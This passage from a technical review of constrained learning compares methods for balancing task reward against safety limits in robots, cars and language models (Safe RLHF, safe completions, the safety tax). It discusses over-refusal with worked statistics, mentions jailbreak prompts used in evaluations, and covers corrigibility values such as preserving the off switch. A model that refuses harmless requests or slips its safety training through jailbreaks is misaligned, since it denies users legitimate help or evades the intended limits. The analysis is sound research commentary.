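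The proof also requires convexity, which roughly means that blending the outputs of two acceptable policies gives another acceptable policy, and that the blend does at least as well on the objective as the two policies do on average. A neural network of fixed size usually cannot represent every such blend, so the theorem does not directly cover the networks that engineers train.

To see whether the method works anyway, Andrews and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated car by copying recordings of an expert. One constraint limited the car's total acceleration, including braking and cornering. The other required the car to brake hard enough to stop before any visible pedestrian. The two conflict when a pedestrian appears late. A car going 10 metres per second, 8 metres from a pedestrian, has to brake at 6.25 metres per second squared, more than an acceleration limit of 5 would allow.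 Removing such moments from the recordings would make the constraints compatible but would also remove the examples of emergency braking.

The expert in the 1,000 recordings was a program that sometimes braked too gently. Andrews and colleagues tested each trained network on 2,000 runs round an oval track:

| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Network, acceleration limit only | 31% |
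| Network, both constraints equal | 14% |
| Network, pedestrians ranked first | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the car could not brake hard enough and hit pedestrians more often than the expert did. Treating the constraints equally led to a compromise that violated both, though by less than the expert had. The car avoided every collision only when the constraints were ranked.

This is good evidence that the order of constraints can matter a great deal when they conflict, but weaker evidence for the particular method. By the last round, the penalty for endangering pedestrians was 45 times as strong as the penalty for excess acceleration. Andrews and colleagues did not test a fixed ratio of 45, which might have worked as well. They also report only one collision rate per method and do not indicate how much it varies between training runs.

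A real car would be harder to train. In the simulation, the training program knew the exact distance to each pedestrian and could check both constraints at every recorded moment. The simulated car could also exceed its acceleration limit. If tyre grip set the limit, ranking pedestrians first would not help a car that was already too close, and the designer would have to make it approach crosswalks more slowly. Andrews and colleagues name more realistic, large-scale tests as a next step.

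### Putting a price on relaxing a limit

A designer may not want one requirement to absorb the whole conflict. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, adapt the requirements during training. In the notation of the robot, their approach adds an adjustable relaxation $u_k$ to each limit and charges for it:

$$\max_{\pi,\;u\ge0}\; J_R(\pi)-h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k+u_k$$

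The designer chooses the relaxation cost $h$. Training loosens each limit until loosening it slightly further would increase $h$ by as much as it improved the training objective. The limit's Lagrange multiplier gives the rate of that improvement, so the rule is easy to apply. *Resilient Constrained Learning* applies the rule to training in general, and *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies it when limits on a forecast's error at each future step may be too strict to meet together.

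A common choice is a quadratic cost, $h(u)=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_k u_k^2$. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the best relaxation for this cost, $u_k=\lambda_k/\beta$. With $\beta=1{,}000$, the delivery robot's bump limit rises by 0.0222. At that point, loosening the limit further adds to the cost at a rate of $1{,}000\times0.0222=22.2$ per bump, which equals the reward gained from an extra bump. The robot drives fast on 62% of its runs, with 0.132 bumps and lateness of 0.188. The multipliers settle instead of growing forever, because the relaxed problem always has a solution.

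But the result would be the same if the lateness limit were still 0.50, when the robot could have met both limits. When the penalty for relaxing a limit is quadratic, the first small relaxation adds almost no penalty, so training loosens any limit that holds back the reward. This may suit a designer whose limit was only a rough guess, but not one whose limit is non-negotiable.

A fixed penalty per unit of relaxation avoids this. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that such a penalty is equivalent to capping the multipliers, which is simple to program, and that it tends to relax only a few constraints. If both of the robot's multipliers are capped at 100 and the lateness limit is 0.50, neither limit changes, because the bump multiplier needs to reach only 22.2. If the lateness limit is 0.20 instead, the bump limit rises to 0.128 and the lateness limit does not change.

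Equal caps on the penalties therefore put punctuality ahead of avoiding bumps, which the designer may not have intended. Each bump the robot avoids causes 2.78 late arrivals, so when the two penalties are equal, allowing the bump gives a smaller total penalty. Raising the cap for bumps to 500 reverses this priority. Penalties that look neutral can thus favor one requirement over another, depending on the units in which the designer counts violations.

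The rule also relaxes requirements most where enforcing them most harms the main objective. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) makes this point about quadratic penalties for relaxing constraints when fine-tuning language models with a separate constraint on each training example. This is sensible when an example is mislabeled, but it may be backwards for safety limits, because the limits that sacrifice the most reward would loosen the most unless the designer penalizes relaxing them much more heavily.

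*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extends the approach to reinforcement learning. Its two algorithms search for the policy and the limits together, with guarantees on both the reward and the constraints. Someone still has to choose the relaxation cost, which raises much the same question as choosing the limits.

### Reducing the task reward when risk is high

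The priority between task and safety can also change from moment to moment. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) wanted to limit the expected future risk in every situation the policy reaches, not just the average over all runs.

Their method, Objective Suppression, trains a network to estimate $Q_i$, the expected future amount of each risk after a given action. It then multiplies the task reward's contribution to the gradient by

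$$\exp\Bigl(-\kappa\sum_i Q_i\Bigr)$$

and weights each risk's contribution by $w_iQ_i$. With $\kappa=3$, the task reward keeps 74% of its influence when the total estimated risk is 0.1, but only 5% when it is 1. Training therefore concentrates on the task in safe situations and on avoiding harm in dangerous ones. This is a gradual version of ranking safety first, and the designer still has to choose $\kappa$ and the weights $w_i$.

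Zhou and colleagues added the method to Recovery RL, an earlier approach with two policies. One does the task, and the other takes over when the estimated risk of an action is too high. They tested the combination on a four-legged simulated robot, which had to avoid obstacles without collapsing, and on a simulated car, which had to avoid collisions and stay in its lane:

| Task and method | Reward | Collisions | Other violations |
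|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, fixed penalty weights | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Robot, Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| Robot, with suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Robot, with suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| Car, fixed penalty weights | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Car, Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Car, with suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13.0 |

Putting safety above the task did not settle conflicts between safety requirements. In Recovery RL, the recovery policy had to keep the robot from both collapsing and hitting obstacles. When Zhou and colleagues weighted collapsing heavily, the policy ignored obstacles, and when they weighted it lightly, the robot tended to collapse in front of obstacles. Objective Suppression eased this conflict. With $\kappa=3$, the robot had a third fewer collisions and earned 5% less reward.

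The driving results are less favourable than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They describe the loss of reward as small, but the average fell by a third. Each method had only three training runs and the results varied widely, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. They also left out the pre-training stage of the original Recovery RL, which may have weakened the comparison. The effect of $\kappa$ is unclear too. Judging by the formula, a larger value should make the robot more cautious, but it had more collisions with $\kappa = 3$ than with $\kappa = 1$.

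Most of the team worked at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. On recorded data from real driving, a variant of the method reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL. The team then used it on real vehicles and says that the results matched the simulation, but gives no figures.

### The argument for a short list

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that designers should have fewer objectives in the first place. The argument first appeared in 2025, and the published version is *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026). It concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and treats it as a conversation between people and machines:

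1. Alignment requires agreement. On each objective, any two parties must expect roughly the same value, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, with high probability.
2. The parties start with different information, and perhaps different beliefs, and have to exchange messages to reach agreement.
3. In the worst case, agreement on one objective does not help with the next, so each objective adds its own communication.
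4. With $M$ objectives and $N$ parties, the total is then at least proportional to $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits.
5. The parties' intelligence does not appear in this formula, so even perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power have to exchange that much.

Nayebi concludes that specifying all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a small set or prioritize among them.

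The argument's weak point is the inference that communication becomes infeasible because it grows with the number of objectives. With two parties and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 27 bits per objective, leaving out an unknown constant. A thousand objectives would need about 27,000 bits, which is less than two pages of text. Nayebi gets an exponential communication requirement by letting the number of objectives itself be exponential, for example with a separate objective for every possible state of the world. The result shows that in the worst case some communication is necessary however intelligent the parties are, but it gives little reason to prefer ten objectives to fifty.

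The third premise is also open to doubt outside the worst case. People's values overlap, so someone who knows how a person feels about lying can guess a good deal about how they feel about fraud. A reader of Nayebi's blog post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* made a related objection, that a language model may learn most human values from its training text and then need only a short pointer to them. Nayebi replied that the model still has to acquire the information at some point. The reader answered that the training text already contains about $10^{15}$ bits and that some bits are much easier to acquire than others. Nayebi's lower bound counts all bits equally, so this objection has some force against the practical conclusion.

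Other results in the paper depend on the number of states an objective has to cover. For example, parties who learn by sampling may need about a million samples to find a difference that shows up once in a million cases. This is a good reason to concentrate tests on rare, dangerous situations, as Nayebi recommends, but it applies even with one objective. The paper's most dramatic figure, a number of operations far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, is also for one objective, with two parties. It is an upper bound for one procedure, so a better procedure might need far fewer operations.

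Agreeing on requirements doesn't ensure that a policy can meet them all. Even if everyone agreed on the delivery robot's two limits, no policy could meet both. A short list of requirements helps with communication, and often with training, but the requirements on it can still conflict.

Nayebi's own short list of values is meant to make a system corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a system with a small set of ranked values would be corrigible in a formal model, and bounds the probability of failure when the system learns those values imperfectly. The blog post lists five values in strict order: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task.

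One reader asked whether keeping humans alive should be a sixth item on the list. Nayebi answered that it fits inside the fourth, as one of several things the system must not irreversibly affect. This keeps the list at five items but does not reduce what people and the system have to agree on, so the number of items is a poor measure of how much a specification requires.

### When a tiny gain outranks everything else

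Strict ranking works badly when the top requirement can always be improved slightly. If the delivery robot's first priority is to minimize bumps, the best policy is to stay parked. Parking avoids the one bump in 50 runs that careful driving causes, but the robot delivers nothing. Parking still ranks higher because the lower requirements count only when two policies have exactly the same bump rate, and parking and driving never do.

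Another reader of Nayebi's post raised the same problem for systems that predict the future. Such a system will almost never estimate that two actions serve the top priority equally well, so in practice it would consider only that priority. Nayebi answered that the safety values in the proposal are tests of the next action and do not depend on long-range predictions. For instance, an action that waits for human approval passes the first test. Several actions can pass a test equally well, so the lower priorities can decide among them. The reader accepted this in the formal model but doubted that anyone could easily train a real system to apply its safety values only to the next action. A test for irreversible effects also needs some margin, since almost any action changes the world slightly more than doing nothing does.

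The usual repair is a threshold, above which further improvement does not count. The designer treats all policies with at most 0.11 bumps per run as equally good on bumps, and the robot can drive again. The level of the threshold matters a great deal. If bumps are the only limited cost, these are the best policies:

| Bump threshold | Best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always parked | 0 |
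| 0.01 | half careful, half parked | 3 |
| 0.02 | always careful | 6 |
| 0.11 | half fast, half careful | 8 |

A threshold helps only if the system can meet it. Suppose people occasionally walk into the robot even when it is parked, and the designer sets the threshold at zero. Every policy exceeds the threshold, so the one that exceeds it least again ranks first, and the robot stays parked.

The designer can instead set a tolerance relative to the best achievable result. In the original example, where a parked robot causes no bumps, a tolerance of 0.02 would allow careful driving on every run. Policies have to be compared with the best result rather than with each other, because pairwise comparisons can leave no best policy. For example, suppose three mixes of fast and careful driving cause 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 bumps per run and earn rewards of about 7.6, 7.8 and 8. If differences in bumps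 below 0.015 are ignored, the second mix beats the first on reward and the third beats the second. But the first and third differ by 0.02, so the first beats the third on bumps, and each mix loses to one of the others.

Thresholds and tolerances move the sharp cutoff without removing it. A policy with 0.1101 bumps per run still ranks below every policy with 0.1100, however much reward it earns, and it would take around ten million runs to measure the average to within 0.0001. A designer can reduce the cutoff's effect by combining a ranking with a penalty, so that a small excess over the threshold subtracts some reward and only a large one overrides the task completely. This gives up the guarantee that no amount of reward can outweigh a violation, so it makes sense only where a slight violation does slight harm.

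## Safety requirements in the training of language models

Companies that train chatbots want them to be helpful and harmless. A limit on harm is easy to meet on its own, because a language model can refuse every request, just as the three-mode robot can avoid every bump by staying parked. The limit is harder to meet when the designer also wants the model to answer harmless requests and keep its skill at mathematics or programming.

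### Turning two judgements into a reward and a cost

For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, usually a user's request, and the action is a whole response $y$. A program can count a robot's bumps but not the harm in a piece of text, so designers train extra networks to imitate people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

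$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one response scores 1 point higher than another, about 73% of people should prefer it, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95% should. Training then raises the language model's average score, with a penalty for differing from a reference model, usually the version it started from.

A single score is awkward when the two goals conflict. Clear instructions for breaking into a car help the person who asked and may harm someone else, so anyone who compares them with a refusal has to weigh one goal against the other on the spot. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two questions. People judged which response was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. The first set of judgements trained a reward model and the second a cost model $c$, which together give a CMDP:

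$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

The averages cover all prompts and all responses the model might give. Dai and colleagues solved this problem with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, since adding 10 to every score would not change any predicted choice. This does not matter for the reward, because the goal of training is only to raise it, but a limit on cost needs a fixed zero. The cost model therefore also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, and a positive cost means the response is unsafe.

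Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful responses. According to *Safe RLHF*, the model became less harmful and performed better. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes an earlier run on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in which harmfulness scores fell while helpfulness scores rose. Fixed scoring models produced both scores, so this is weaker evidence than human judgements. If the result is right, Alpaca-7B started well short of the Pareto front.

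### What an average limit allows

Like the robot's bump limit, the limit in Safe RLHF applies only to an average, here taken over prompts, so a model can meet it and still give some very harmful responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) lists a limit of −3 among the settings of Beaver-v3, a published Safe RLHF model. Suppose 95 out of 100 responses score −5 and the other five score 30, far into the unsafe range. The average is −3.25, so the model meets the limit. Extra caution on harmless prompts can lower the average enough to offset harmful responses to other prompts.

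A limit on every response would rule this out, but Du and colleagues consider the resulting training problem too hard to solve with neural networks. Taken literally, the limit may even be impossible to meet, because a language model normally gives every possible string of tokens, including the harmful ones, at least a tiny probability.

There are intermediate options. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit on harm, and sets out to provide such a guarantee. This accounts for errors in estimating harm from limited data, but it doesn't give the same confidence in each response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes work that constrains the whole distribution of costs, because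 an average can miss rare but severe failures.

### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed weight $w$ that applies only to the excess over the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)-w\max\bigl(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

They prefer this for two reasons. The guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to the average of many policies, and nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large language model. They also think adjusting the multiplier makes training less stable, and it takes extra computation.

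For the three-mode robot with its bump limit of 0.11, any weight above 22.2 makes half-and-half the single best policy, which no fixed weight on every bump could do.

For language models, Pandit and colleagues prove a bound on the excess. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the penalty, $V$ its excess over the limit and $\pi^*$ the best feasible policy. Since $\pi^*$ pays no penalty,

$$J_R(\hat\pi)-wV\ge J_R(\pi^*)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad V\le\frac{J_R(\hat\pi)-J_R(\pi^*)}{w}$$

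If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the excess is at most $R_{\max}/w$. The printed theorem also allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, and the bound should then be twice as large. The bound assumes that training finds the best policy, and it applies only to average cost. Pandit and colleagues say that enforcing the limit on each response would make training brittle.

The designer still has to choose the weight, which Pandit and colleagues did by trying several values. The training algorithm also has to estimate the average cost to determine whether the penalty applies. Near the limit, a noisy estimate could switch the whole penalty on and off from one update to the next.

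Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model because they thought it reacted to alarming words. One response in their examples tells a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this response 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while theirs scored it 0.05.

They blame part of this on the comparisons, which teach the cost model to give one response a higher cost even when both are harmless. For $k$ responses to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons but only $k$ labels of safe or unsafe, so 50 responses give 1,225 comparisons and 50 labels. With so many more comparisons than labels, training can raise a harmless response's cost above the threshold for unsafe. The new cost model learns only from the labels.

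People compared the new system with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new system 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the new system gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these counts relied on the new system's own cost model to classify the responses. The human preferences are better evidence, though they do not separate the effect of the fixed penalty from that of the new cost model.

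### Preference training with two models

Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model itself. Du and colleagues avoid training the two scoring models by extending direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy reweights the reference model:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

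Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference model. The method uses this formula in reverse:

1. Train one model on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. The change in its probability for each response, relative to the reference model, reveals differences in reward.
2. Write the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt in terms of the difference in reward and the second model's probabilities:

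$$c_1-c_2=\frac1\lambda\left[(r_1-r_2)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

3. Train the second model so that these cost differences predict people's judgements of which response is more harmful.
4. Estimate the second model's average cost, adjust the multiplier and repeat.

Du and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one 96-gigabyte GPU, whereas Safe RLHF used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. They say Beaver-v3 still performed better than their models.

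Their guarantee covers a policy picked at random from all the rounds. In practice, they either fixed the multiplier at a whole number from 1 to 4 or started from the model with a multiplier of 2 and adjusted it for 20 training steps. For the adjusted version, they tried four limits on average cost:

| Limit on cost | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
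| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Loosening the limit on cost made the model more helpful and less harmless, as expected. Harmlessness here is the cost with its sign reversed. But the limit is hard to interpret, because the average cost measured in testing was 3.05 under a limit of 1.495. Training and testing used different cost models, and their scales evidently differ.

The trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness also suggests that 20 steps may have been too few. Answering a random 68% of prompts with the loosest model and the rest with the strictest would give the same average harmlessness as the 1.495 model, but helpfulness about 7 points higher. A well-trained model should do at least as well as this random mix.

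The adjusted multiplier does not clearly beat a fixed one either. In another table, which lists the same test set and two scoring models, a fixed multiplier of 3 scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness. Both scores are better than those of the adjusted multiplier at its chosen limit of 1.495. These results are hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' statement that the adjustment greatly improves performance.

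### Applying the limit when the model answers

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply the constraint when it answers. In the version that worked best, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores each one as $r-\lambda c$, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car, and the model writes three responses with these made-up rewards and costs:

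| Response | Reward | Cost | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.6 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1.4 | −7 |
| Advice to call a locksmith | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −4 | 0 | 2.4 | 8 |

With no multiplier, the user gets the full instructions. With a multiplier of 0.6 the user gets the advice, and with 2 a refusal.

The designer can find the multiplier without retraining the language model. Under the reweighting formula above, a larger multiplier never raises the average cost. A program can therefore generate responses to a small set of prompts once, then search for the multiplier at which the estimated average cost equals the limit. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this multiplier was 0.6.

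On 1,024 test prompts, this method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO for safety, and similarly harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. Because the method chooses among finished responses, it gives the user a harmful one if all of them are harmful. The multiplier also suits only prompts like those used to find it.

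The result depended on the judge, and changing the multiplier made little difference when GPT-4o-mini rated the responses. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merged the two qualities into one general impression and that the specialised models are better judges. That is plausible, but the specialised models may also detect differences that a person would not notice. Du and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to rate safer models as more helpful, and ratings like these can hide a trade-off that users would notice.

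### The safety tax

Safety training can also weaken skills that have nothing to do with harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied this in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They took three models with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same Qwen model, and trained each on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two datasets:

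- DirectRefusal pairs each question with one fixed thought, that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal.
- SafeChain contains long chains of thought that differ from question to question.

They tested reasoning on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of science questions at doctoral level. To measure harm, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions, and another model counted the harmful answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B:

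| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points, leaving it lower than before reasoning training. With SafeChain, accuracy fell by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

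For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report reasoning accuracy on GPQA only:

| Model | GPQA: before, DirectRefusal, SafeChain | Harmful answers: before, DirectRefusal, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6%, 40.4%, 54.5% | 50.7%, 6.3%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5%, 34.8%, 41.4% | 29.5%, 1.2%, 30.5% |

Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a safety tax and suggest that it may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But LIMO-32B lost 8 points of accuracy with SafeChain without becoming safer. DirectRefusal may reduce accuracy so much because it repeatedly teaches the model to stop after one short thought, a habit that could carry over to mathematics. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They trained the models only to imitate examples, and say that reinforcement learning might give different results.

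### Whether the goals or the training cause the loss

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, claim to have nearly removed the tax with better examples. They collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a safety policy for each of eight categories, such as privacy or self-harm, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer each instruction by working through the relevant policy. GPT-4o then graded each response on whether it was safe, applied the right rules and reasoned soundly. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and from these they kept a varied set of 1,000.

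They trained five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table gives averages over four safety tests and five tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| Parameters | Safe responses: before, after | Reasoning accuracy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8%, 90.3% | 44.2%, 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4%, 93.3% | 60.4%, 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7%, 94.6% | 56.3%, 55.2% |
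| 14 billion | 64.5%, 95.6% | 70.2%, 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4%, 96.1% | 74.8%, 76.1% |

On average, the share of safe responses rose by 40 percentage points and reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The largest model's overall accuracy rose. It did better on programming and GPQA but solved two fewer of the 30 AIME problems.

Huang and colleagues also trained that model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on 1,000 examples for five epochs, as Wang and colleagues did. Its GPQA accuracy fell by 15 points with DirectRefusal and 1 point with SafeChain, and rose by 5 points with STAR-1. Five points is only ten questions, so the rise may be due to chance, but the 15-point fall is much harder to explain that way.

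The two studies differed in learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, as well as in their examples. Wang and colleagues used a rate one fifth as large as Huang and colleagues did. Smaller steps could by themselves preserve more of the model's earlier skills. To separate the effects, someone would have to train the same model separately on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 at both learning rates.

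Even so, the evidence suggests that the tax comes mainly from how training changes the network rather than from the goals themselves. Refusing to write a phishing email and solving an equation are responses to different prompts, so one model can do both, as the 32-billion-parameter STAR-1 model does. Better examples or smaller steps in training can therefore reduce the loss of accuracy in mathematics.

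Helpfulness and safety conflict when the same response is both useful and dangerous. A detailed answer about how a toxin spreads might help a doctor or a poisoner, and changing the training examples cannot make the answer useful to only one of them.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests. It is easy to miss in safety tests that contain only harmful requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Mathematics tests would not reveal much over-refusal either, because few mathematics problems look harmful. The label "harmful" can also be doubtful. One question labelled harmful in Huang and colleagues' paper asks for a Spanish swear word, and the DirectRefusal model declined to give one, which a language teacher might consider over-refusal.

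Most requests are harmless, so even a small error rate on them can produce many mistaken refusals. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and that a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It answers five harmful requests and refuses 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes. Training the model to refuse more often might prevent a few of the five harmful answers but could add hundreds of mistaken refusals.

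XSTest, a public test with 450 prompts, measures both errors by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. Pandit and colleagues had people judge both systems' responses. Safe RLHF correctly answered 221 harmless prompts and refused 179 harmful ones, while the new system correctly answered 225 and refused 191. The gap is small even though Safe RLHF's cost model classified the same responses very poorly, so a cost model that is oversensitive to alarming words does not necessarily produce a language model that refuses as readily.

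### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal training asks the model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either answer it fully or decline. This works badly for dual-use requests, which have both innocent and malicious uses, because the model usually can't tell who is asking. In 2025, OpenAI moved to a method that judges the response instead of the person's presumed intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes it in two stages:

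1. The model learns from examples that reason through OpenAI's written safety policies.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards helpful responses and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to how severe the harm could be. Indirect help also earns reward, for example when the model suggests a safe alternative.

The model can therefore explain how a toxin affects the body without explaining how to make it. Partial answers like this help a model that could previously only comply or refuse, much as careful driving helps the delivery robot. If the robot could only drive fast or park, the best it could do within its bump limit would be to drive fast on 55% of its runs and earn 5.5. With careful driving as a third mode, it earns 8 under the same limit.

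OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained with safe completions, with its earlier model o3. It reported that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts, had less severe failures, and was much more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of safe completions. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments and says that human and automated judges consistently preferred safe completions to refusal training. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the direction of the result is plausible because the method gives the model more options.

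The penalty is soft, however, so a response with a small risk can still score higher than a safer one if it is helpful enough. That is sensible for minor harms but questionable for catastrophic ones, unless their penalty is too large for any amount of helpfulness to outweigh. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It does not change which requests the model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

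### When written rules contradict each other

STAR-1 and OpenAI's method both train a model to reason from written policies, so any contradiction in the policies becomes part of the training. STAR-1 can assign an instruction to more than one of its eight categories, each with its own rules. Suppose a user asks for the address of a friend who has just sent a suicidal message. A privacy rule might forbid giving out a private address, while a self-harm rule might require the model to do what it can to get the friend help. Both rules are reasonable, and a model can follow both in most conversations, but here giving the address would break the privacy rule and withholding it may break the self-harm rule.

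A single definition can also contain a contradiction. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains anything that could assist misuse, whatever the user's intent. But their examples of safe responses include some about ethical hacking in an educational setting. A useful lesson on how attackers break into computers could also help an attacker, so two careful annotators might label the same lesson differently.

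The model then learns from whichever examples it sees. If half of them follow one rule and half follow the other, it may follow each rule about half the time, even if nobody intended that. A limit on the average will not reveal the problem, because conflicts are rare among ordinary prompts. Strict filtering might make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues kept only responses with full marks for applying the right rules, and responses to cases in which two rules clash seem less likely to get full marks. If so, the model gets the least practice with these conflicts, which are the cases where it most needs guidance.

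One remedy is to rank the rules. Putting safety first works only if risks below some threshold don't override helpfulness, because refusing is nearly always slightly safer than answering. Pandit and colleagues set this threshold very low by counting any possible help to a wrongdoer as unsafe. OpenAI's safe completions approach considers how severe the harm would be instead. The first approach is easier to apply consistently, but it will reject more of the useful answers.

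Designers also have to decide how much of their safety requirements to write as explicit rules. Explicit rules are easy to check. Two annotators who apply a ban on revealing private addresses will usually agree, and an outsider can test whether the model obeys it. They may also improve training, since Wang and colleagues credit much of STAR-1's success to examples that reason from specific policies. But each new rule can conflict with every earlier one. Eight rules form 28 pairs that could conflict, and 100 rules form 4,950. Conflicts can also arise among three or more rules.

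A model that relies less on rules and more on judgement faces fewer such conflicts and has more room to handle cases that the designer did not foresee. A rule against discussing lockpicking would fail the novelist, just as the cost model that reacted to alarming words did. But judgement is harder to audit. If a model declines a request because the risks seemed to outweigh the benefits, an outsider has little to check the decision against, and another model trained on the same principles might decide differently.

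Explicit rules are most useful for severe harms that are easy to recognise, because a mistaken refusal there does much less damage than a mistaken answer. For the many milder or ambiguous requests, a long list of bans is more likely to produce over-refusal and contradictions. Designers can look for conflicts before training by writing prompts to which two rules apply and asking several people to respond using only the written rules. If those people disagree, the rules do not resolve the conflict, and more training on them will not resolve it.

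## How learned policies fail compared with hand-designed systems

Hand-designed control systems can also face requirements that they cannot meet together, but they tend to fail in different ways from trained policies. Many of them use model predictive control (MPC). An engineer writes a mathematical model of the machine, and at every step a program uses the model to plan a short stretch ahead:

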